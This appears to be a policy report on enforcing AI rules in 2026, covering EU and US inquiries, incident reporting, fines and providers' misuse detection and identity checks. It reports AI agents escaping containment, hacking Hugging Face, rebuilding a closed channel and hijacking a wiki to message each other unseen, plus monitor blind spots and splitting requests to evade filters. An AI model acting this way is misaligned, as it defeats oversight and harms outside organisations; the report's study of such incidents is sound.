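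Refusing to answer a regulator's request is punishable in itself, as is giving a false answer. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, advises developers to set up legal review and accuracy checks before they reply. These violations are easier to prove than a bad risk assessment, because officials can use paperwork alone to show that a company didn't reply or that its reply contradicts its own records. To prove that a company assessed a risk badly, they have to win a technical argument against people who know the model better.

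Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported two days later only that they had gone out that week. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Most of this was apparently about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told Euractiv that questions about security went only to some developers of the most advanced models, because officials were already in close contact with others. Those developers had to explain:

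- how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the advice they get;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, says the documents were titled "Simple request for information". If a company ignores one, the Commission first sends a second request, and can fine the company if it ignores that too.

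Others can also bring information to the AI Office through three channels, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. Any person or company can complain about a suspected breach. A firm that builds products on someone else's model can report that the developer gave it poor documentation or neglected its copyright or security duties. People who work with a developer can use a confidential whistleblower tool. The law firm Sorainen records that the tool opened in November 2025, well before the Commission could act on a tip. Firms that build on a model may turn out to be the most productive source, since they test it constantly and have a commercial reason to complain.

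The office is small for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Its AI safety unit had about 40 in September, according to a New York Times report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also quotes Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's party, who said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

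### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

A later round of requests concerned the summer's break-ins. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but officials reportedly found the documents insufficient and therefore sent formal requests. Constantin (2026) relays this in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October.

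The Commission described its questions in November, in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It asked both companies about every time a model had breached containment, about any effects on the EU, and about what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. Members of the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts appointed in June, contributed some of the questions. Asking for every instance is sensible, because a company that leaves one out risks having a victim or an employee reveal it later.

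By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources, who say the Commission is preparing to investigate both companies and may start in December or January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who thinks the exemption plainly covers the tests. He calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped. An unnamed Commission official agrees that the office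 won't enforce the Act during testing, but argues that the Act becomes enforceable once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written by Küsters for the think tank CEP, argues that the duty to report serious incidents applies only to models already on the market, so the most consequential AI security incident so far probably didn't have to be reported. Digital SME disagrees, because one of the two models OpenAI was testing, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. Küsters' argument fits the other, unreleased model better.

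The text of the Act also gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks that may stem from their "development" as well as from their sale and use. That fits the theory, which Stanciuc attributes to people familiar with the case, that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment. A developer that has never put a model of this class on the market could object that the article doesn't apply to it yet, but OpenAI and Anthropic can't easily do so because both sell such models in Europe. The Commission therefore has an arguable case, but its powers over a model that exists only inside the company remain doubtful until a court rules on them.

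Both outcomes would have side effects. If everything before release is exempt, a developer can avoid the rules by keeping its strongest models in-house, where they can still do its research. If the Commission fines companies based on incidents they disclosed themselves, other companies may disclose less. Küsters points to aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft. They look for causes and leave punishment to others, which makes it easier for people to tell them the truth.

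### How long an incident can stay hidden

Before a regulator hears of an incident, the developer has to notice it and decide to report it. Both steps took a long time in 2026. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI missed it for days, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). Küsters, citing an August talk by two OpenAI employees, says roughly two months passed before the agents' activity was discovered. The longer period probably includes misbehaviour that led up to the attack. The agents had been sharing their discoveries with one another through an internal company system. When OpenAI closed that channel, a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days.

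OpenAI had monitoring that should have caught this. Some of the models had even written in their reasoning that they were doing something illegitimate. But staff found the problem only because unusually heavy traffic caused an unrelated failure. Küsters thinks the difficulty is the number of runs a monitor has to watch. Suppose one run in 100,000 goes seriously wrong, and the monitor catches every one of these but also flags 1% of harmless runs. A million runs then produce ten real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Investigators can easily find the telling passage after an incident, but nobody could have picked it out at the time.

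Other cases took longer to reach the authorities. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Most dated from May or June, before the attack on Hugging Face, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Outsiders would know far less about how often such incidents happen if OpenAI had not published these cases, but OpenAI chose what to publish and when.

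OpenAI also sent the Commission a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring and used to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but wouldn't give its date, so outsiders can't judge whether it came "without undue delay". The spokesperson said incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take. In the Hugging Face case, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a corporate blog post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act.

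Legal deadlines shorten only the second delay, because they run from discovery. SB 53 allows 15 days, so a developer that noticed a reportable incident after 60 days could report it on day 75 and still be on time. The EU's code of practice allows five days for an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, also counted from when the developer becomes aware of it. To shorten the first delay, a regulator would have to check the developer's monitoring. It could require developers to stage harmless incidents and record how long their staff take to find them, much as companies send their own employees fake phishing emails.

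A regulator can also judge the reporting system by who reports incidents first. Hugging Face detected its intruder before OpenAI said anything. If victims, journalists or researchers keep reporting incidents before developers do, the developers are either monitoring poorly or holding reports back. In that case, many incidents that victims don't notice are probably going unrecorded.

### What American law adds

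California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new leading model, and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. Every three months by default, they must also send that office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This last duty applies before a model's release, the period in dispute in Europe. However, it covers only assessments that a developer has made, and the state receives only a summary.

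The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model or loss of control over it only if someone is killed or injured, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody has reported injuries from the attack on Hugging Face, one of the best-known AI incidents of the year, so a lawyer could argue that it did not have to be reported in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

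New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties with a shorter deadline of 72 hours. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to the incidents of 2026.

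The most visible American responses to those incidents have relied on older laws. Bot Mutiny lists two such responses. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. A legal non-profit has also sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law, a suit OpenAI calls completely without merit. Hacking laws have the advantage of applying to the break-in whether or not the model was on the market, but they usually require intent. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believes that OpenAI had none, and it's unclear how a court would treat the intent of an AI agent.

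The federal government has tried to displace state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a moratorium on such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress or a court overrides it. The dispute still weakens enforcement, because a state attorney general who brings a first case against a large developer may have to fight the federal government as well.

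### When a fine deters a breach

Suppose that breaking a rule is worth G to a company, and that the company expects to pay a fine F with probability p. The fine deters the breach only if the expected cost exceeds the gain:

p × F > G, or p > G ÷ F

Suppose a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could gain $500 million from a breach, perhaps by releasing a model several weeks earlier. The European maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion, which deters the breach only if the company thinks its chance of paying is above one in three. Under SB 53, the maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.002% of revenue. The gain is 500 times that amount, so the fine can't deter the breach even if the company is certain to pay. Prosecutors would have to prove 500 separate violations to cancel the gain. New York's higher penalty of $3 million is still far below the gain.

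A probability of one in three is hard to reach because p combines several chances. If the regulator has a 60% chance of detecting the breach, a 70% chance of then proving it, and an 80% chance of successfully defending the fine in court, the probability that the company pays is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%. That is barely enough if the regulator imposes the maximum fine, but if it usually asks for half, the required probability rises to two in three.

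Growth weakens the European cap further, because Article 101 bases it on turnover in the preceding financial year. If the company's revenue that year was only $20 billion, the cap is $600 million and the required probability is 83%. A regulator can lower the required probability by also making the company give up its gain. The company then loses F + G if caught, and the required probability falls to G ÷ (F + G), which is 25% in the original example.

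The Commission can also take a model off the market, which could cost a company much more than a fine. If the company made a fifth of its $50 billion in annual sales in the EU, a six-month suspension would cost it about $5 billion in sales, more than three times the maximum fine. A 10% chance of that loss would match the $500 million gain. But the Commission might hesitate to suspend a model that thousands of European businesses rely on, and a company that expects it to hesitate will take the threat less seriously.

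OpenAI has already faced consequences that no regulator imposed. It stopped developing and testing its most advanced models for two weeks after the attack, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). Delangue also asked it for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports. That is a hundred times SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation. Reputation may matter more than usual now because, according to an essay that Uuk summarises, OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to list their shares, and investors dislike open investigations. But the money at stake also encourages companies to take risks, according to the same essay.

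A company that expects to deal with the same officials for years has reason to keep their trust, since a regulator that has caught it in one violation will ask for more documents and believe less of what it hears. An advantage of liability is that damages grow with the harm, whereas SB 53's penalty is capped at $1 million however many people suffer. But a small developer facing a claim for tens of billions of dollars would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, so the largest possible harms influence its decisions too little.

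The formula also assumes that someone chose to break the rule. OpenAI chose how much to spend on containing and watching its agents, but it did not choose to attack Hugging Face. G in such a case is the money and time saved by spending less on those precautions. Managers may not know that they have broken the law until something goes wrong, and the threat of a fine affects them only if they expect officials to examine their spending decisions afterwards. One remedy is to make named people responsible. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of American listed companies personally certify their financial reports and face criminal penalties if they knowingly certify false ones. Requiring executives to certify safety reports in the same way would give them a reason to ask awkward questions before signing.

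### What insiders can reveal

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which Aaron Scher of MIRI presented in 2026, examines how governments could enforce a treaty banning research into more capable AI, and explains why monitoring chips can't replace human sources. About half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s, an amount that Scher considers effectively impossible to detect. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster. That cluster is easier to find, but by then researchers have done much of the forbidden work.

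Researchers are easier to count than small computing clusters. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of them worldwide matter for the most advanced work. He thinks criminal penalties would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Employees can also disclose things that power meters and chip records don't show, such as what a project is for, which results managers kept out of a report, and whether the company is already using a model in its daily work while calling it a prototype.

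The paper lists 28 candidate mechanisms. Eight are for finding secret projects, 12 for watching organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking how declared chips are used, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Several of the 12 would also suit an ordinary regulator:

- At least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. This is cheap, but a competent cheat can choose the signatories.
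- The company keeps meeting notes, code changes and records of its computing jobs, and hands over whatever inspectors select. Inspectors can compare them with the products it releases.
- An AI system reads the company's code and reports only possible violations, which protects trade secrets. Inspectors have to make sure that it sees all the code and that nobody has manipulated it.
- Outside evaluators test new models for improvements that the declared work can't explain. The results can only justify further questions, because current methods can't reliably predict how capable a model should be, and some models can recognise when they are being tested.

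For secret projects, Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective methods. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The same percentages would give an informant $150 million to $450 million of the European maximum in the example above, but only $100,000 to $300,000 of a $1 million penalty under SB 53. A senior AI researcher may earn more than that in a year. Low fines therefore give informants little financial incentive, even under a law that promises them a share, which SB 53 does not.

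SB 53 does protect some of them. If an employee is responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, the developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report. Other employees, such as an accountant who spots payments for an undeclared data centre, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation.

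The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and member states must forbid retaliation. However, most of the leading developers employ their researchers in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels, but if her employer dismisses her for it, she will probably have to seek a remedy in an American court.

Baker and colleagues suggest that employees visit the verifier in person where an employer or a state might intercept messages. Everyone would go, and every visit would last the same time, so the employer couldn't tell who had talked. They admit this would be impractical for a company with 100,000 staff. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, which might matter more than money to someone who reports on a government.

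Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect, which would leave few people to report a secret project. But monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring employees, so inspectors could read everything the systems write on declared machines, though nothing on hidden ones. Scher also warns that governments could misuse many of his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, though he considers whistleblower programmes among the least dangerous.

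## Policing the users of a hosted model

Regulators find it hard to supervise the companies that host AI models, and these companies in turn have to police everyone who uses their models. They are well placed to do so because every request passes through their servers. They can see the request and the answer, which account sent the request, when, from what network address, and whose payment card paid for it. They can act on what they find immediately, without going to court.

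The provider can't see what a user does with an answer. If a business uses Anthropic's Claude models to diagnose patients, the company's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review each diagnosis first. Anthropic can see the request but not whether a doctor read the answer, so it largely has to trust the customer. It can much more easily enforce rules against asking for something, such as malware.

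### From use policy to police report

Enforcement starts with the use policy. Anthropic's policy forbids fraud, weapons design and breaking into computers, among many other things. It also forbids reselling access without permission, training another model on Claude's answers, and returning under a new account after a ban. The policy covers both direct customers and people who reach Claude through another company's product. Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

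The developer then trains the model to refuse forbidden requests. Trained refusals apply in every conversation and need no staff, but the model has to judge each request by what the user tells it, and users can lie.

Automatic filters, or classifiers, are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers separately from the main model. According to OpenAI, a classifier can block a request, slow it down or pass it to another model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how hard it is to set a filter well. When the company released Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time, the filter sent almost all biology questions, including harmless ones about lab results and symptoms, to a weaker model, Opus 5. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers.

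Anthropic then rewrote the filter's rules with advice from outside experts, made new training examples from the rules and retrained the filter. In its tests, the number of biology questions that went to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for their research, as Anthropic concedes. The company says the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no figure for how many.

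Providers also check accounts instead of single conversations. They can examine what one customer has asked over several weeks, or look for accounts that share a payment card and send synchronised requests. If something looks serious, human investigators take over. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says that the investigators' leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, partner organisations and public sources. The investigators work out what the user was doing and, where they can, who the user is. Users' own requests sometimes help them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people behind a covert influence campaign who had ChatGPT edit internal work reports that revealed their security precautions.

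The provider can then warn the user, slow or limit the account, suspend it or close it. It may also inform the authorities. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child abuse reports, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with a list of known abuse images. A classifier for previously unknown images produced another 2,018. Hash matching is accurate because someone has already identified the illegal images. There is no such list for conversations in which someone plans a fraud or an attack, so a provider has to rely on classifiers and judgement.

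### How rare harm produces false alarms

Suppose a model has 100 million conversations a day, 100 of them seriously harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 95 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, even though it is an excellent filter by most standards. A second, independent check keeps 90% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones, which leaves about 86 harmful and 1,000 harmless.

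| Stage | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | About 100 million | 1 in a million |
| Flagged by the filter | 95 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| Kept by the second check | About 86 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 13 |

If a person needs ten minutes to review a flagged conversation, reviewing everything the filter flags would take nearly 2,100 people working eight hours a day. Reviewing only what remains after the second check would take 23. But with the second check, the system misses more harmful conversations, up from five a day to 14 or 15, which is more than 5,000 a year.

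The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two filters that both react to the word "virus" will flag many of the same medical students. If the second check kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, reviewers would have to review 20,000 innocent conversations a day. A check of different evidence, such as the account's history, is more likely to be independent than another filter on the same text.

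A provider that skipped human review and closed every account that failed both checks would wrongly ban about 1,000 people a day. Careful reviewers would prevent most of these bans, but if they wrongly upheld 2% of the false alarms, 20 innocent customers a day would still lose their accounts. A provider can reduce the damage by matching its response to the strength of its evidence, for instance by refusing one answer when the evidence is weak and closing the account only when it is strong.

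Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. For the previous six months, it had reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. About 3.5% of bans led to an appeal in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%. The rise could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became more willing to correct them.

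There were probably more wrongful bans than the 42,000 reversals, since some innocent people don't bother to appeal. The total is almost certainly below the roughly 1.2 million there would be if 11% of all bans were wrong, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. Anthropic could estimate the error rate among uncontested bans to within about two percentage points by reviewing a random sample of 1,000.

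### When each request looks innocent

A filter that reads one conversation at a time can find only harm visible in that conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to buy goods through other countries for Russian government and defence customers. He asked for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Honest purchasing departments ask for the same things every day, and Anthropic calls each request "individually mundane".

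In another case, a Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 people talked to more than 4,700 invented characters played by Claude. The company's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app. The company deceived customers by telling them, outside the conversations, that they would meet only real people.

Splitting a harmful project into many requests can make it much harder to detect. Suppose someone divides a project into 50 requests, each as innocent-looking as an average conversation. The filter in the example above flags each request with a probability of 0.1%, so it has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.999^50) of flagging at least one. If the whole project had appeared in one conversation, the chance would have been 95%.

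Reviewing all of an account's requests together can reveal how they are connected, unless the user spreads them over many accounts or several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some users use different AI models at different stages of an operation. Each provider then sees only part of it. Providers can share what they find, and Anthropic says it does, but one of them must first notice that the part it sees is suspicious.

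Sometimes even the complete record doesn't settle the question. In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous but could also help produce a vaccine. Anthropic investigated because the work was to take place at a military institute, and discovered a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell access. It closed the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform later used more permissive models from other companies for questions that Claude would refuse.

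In two other cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, which can be made into medicines or weapons. Anthropic designed its filter to stop novices from making known weapons, so it let through most of this work, which was by professionals on new compounds. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm. It concludes that no filter can reliably infer intent in such fields, and that the provider needs to know who is asking.

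### The distillation campaigns

The largest published cases of misuse across many accounts involve distillation. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the companies reached it through resellers. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it.

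Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Each request looked harmless on its own. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on such requests, all aimed at the same narrow abilities. Some accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests in a synchronised pattern.

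Anthropic attributed the campaigns by comparing network addresses and the technical data attached to requests, and some other companies confirmed that they had seen the same users. Anthropic traced the data to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The timing of the third campaign fitted MiniMax's published product plans. Anthropic discovered that campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

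iTiger's *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"* reported that Moonshot and MiniMax had given no formal response. Many commentators had little sympathy for Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalls that it had paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. Anthropic's critics have a point about double standards, but this has no bearing on whether the accounts were fraudulent.

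The dispute soon involved governments. In April, the White House said it would share intelligence about distillation campaigns with American AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other countries. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* quotes an earlier denial from the Chinese embassy in Washington, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. In July, after Moonshot released its model Kimi K3, China's commerce ministry rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models. It also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to a summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

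The US agencies' joint advisory of 8 September went further than earlier accusations. It listed which American models each of the six accused companies had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies also judged that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Chan's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called the charges groundless and distillation a normal technique. It also said that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures.

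Anthropic's September report suggests that the bans in February did not stop the practice. It describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the total for all three companies in February. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, roughly 850 for each of the 3,500 accounts involved. After Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another. Part of the increase since February may be due to better detection.

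Outsiders can't check these attributions, because Anthropic holds the account records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with the accused firms and wants stricter controls on chip exports. But OpenAI has made similar accusations, Google has reported attempts to distil its models, and three government agencies have endorsed the charge. The large-scale use of disguised accounts therefore seems well established. Anthropic's statement that the Chinese models' progress depends on it "in significant part" is less certain and harder to test.

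Providers have responded by closing accounts and by making the answers less useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and Anthropic has tightened how its software handles that reasoning in long conversations. Anthropic also tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts so it can act against all of them at once. If an account shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can require proof of identity.

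### Identity checks and tiers of access

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users asked to verify their identity must show a physical, government-issued identity document and may also have to take a live selfie. Persona, a specialist company, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can look at them, for example during an appeal, but says it keeps no copies and doesn't use them for training. In June 2026 a spokesperson said the checks applied to a small group of flagged accounts and gave their holders a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). An identity document can also show nationality, which became important under the US export order of June 2026.

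A user's identity matters most for abilities that are equally useful for attack and defence. Someone a bank has asked to test its security may need the same software as someone who wants to rob it. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse fewer requests for such work from approved users. The table summarises the requirements in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised in October 2026, and in OpenAI's rules for its Daybreak programme.

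| Tier | Who can apply | Main requirements | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check | Malware analysis, response to break-ins, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also background checks and evidence of professional standing | Authorised break-in tests and attack tools |
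| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also a detailed review with the US government | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | OpenAI's approval | Fewer refusals on the strongest models; some specialised models |

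Approval doesn't remove every limit. For example, Anthropic forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data in all tiers, and normally keeps records of approved users' conversations to look for abuse. It runs a similar programme for life scientists. Anthropic's later models make the distinction between users explicit. *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy access to Fable, but only approved users get Mythos.

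Checking the account holder's identity is of little use if someone else can take over the account. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole an access key, the password-like code that lets software use a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic now requires organisations in its cyber programme to replace these keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will bar the keys from Defense Access. OpenAI gave individual members until 1 October to register a physical security key, a small device needed to log in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they must also pass a government ID check.

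The evidence that these measures work is encouraging but limited. All the malicious cyber activity Anthropic reported in September involved models with weaker safeguards than Fable and Mythos. But Fable 5 came out in 2026 and was available for only part of the period, and the report can include only what Anthropic detected. Two cases give more direct support. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on the stronger ones would have blocked the work. Anthropic thinks the help he received was mostly clerical. The Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities after the safeguards made the attempt less productive.

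Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because its staff considered their safeguards weaker. Strict safeguards at one company can thus protect its strongest model while moving some of the misuse to other models, including ones that run outside any provider's servers. These cases also provide more evidence about filters than about identity checks. Judging the checks would require comparing how often approved and ordinary users misuse the models, and only the companies have the records to do that.

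### Privacy, exclusion and private power

People distrust identity checks for several reasons. Persona collects faces and passports, and SC Media notes that users had already criticised how long it keeps data and its links to the investor Peter Thiel. Security researchers may also have good reasons to remain anonymous, for instance when exposing a flaw in a powerful company's product. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the new rules to banks' identity checks and observes that offensive security research on these models can no longer be done from an anonymous account.

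Monitoring also raises a broader privacy problem, because a provider can learn a lot about people who never agreed to its terms. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been passing some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers. Its investigation helped expose the practice, but it also uncovered login details for a Russian government database and surveillance records of a man in Chengdu, entered by people who did not know that an American company would receive them.

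Many businesses therefore insist that a provider keep none of their data. That protects trade secrets, but it deprives investigators of the history they need to connect innocent-looking requests. The platform for life scientists used such an arrangement to hide its contents. Anthropic is introducing a system that stores the records on the customer's cloud servers, where automatic checks can examine them. By default, the customer does any human review. This should work for a bank worried about a rogue employee, but it is less reassuring if the customer is the suspect.

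Tiered access also excludes some defenders. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and neither company lets individuals apply for its higher tiers. A small security firm that wants Anthropic's Red Team Access may need to show a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work, so a talented newcomer could have to wait. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a group of American organisations. Such restrictions may leave defenders in other countries with weaker tools than their attackers, especially if the attackers have gained access to the models some other way.

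Users whom a provider turns away have little recourse. OpenAI and Anthropic each write their own rules, investigate breaches and decide appeals. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain why a user failed it. The company once removed some Daybreak Blue members' access because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised, but the members had to apply again with no guarantee of success. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

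That may be tolerable for a chatbot with many competitors, but it is harder to defend if a few models become essential for scientific or security work. An independent body could hear appeals, as ombudsmen do for bank customers in many countries, and it would need to see only the disputed case. Governments could also set the criteria for the most sensitive tiers. The US government already takes part in Anthropic's reviews for Specialized Access, which gives those decisions some public authority but may not reassure foreign applicants.

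### What a provider's own figures can show

The laboratories' threat reports are the main public source on how people misuse hosted models. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail for a thorough study. It banned more than 1.4 million accounts for all reasons in the second half of 2025 alone.

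Investigated cases show what determined wrongdoers do, but the companies select the most notable ones, so their number is a poor measure of how common misuse is. The ban totals include nearly all of a company's bans, but Anthropic doesn't break its total down by reason. It bans people for using Claude from an unsupported country as well as for planning crimes. The rise from 1.45 million to 11.4 million bans in six months could therefore come from more misuse, better detection, more customers or a few operators creating fake accounts in bulk.

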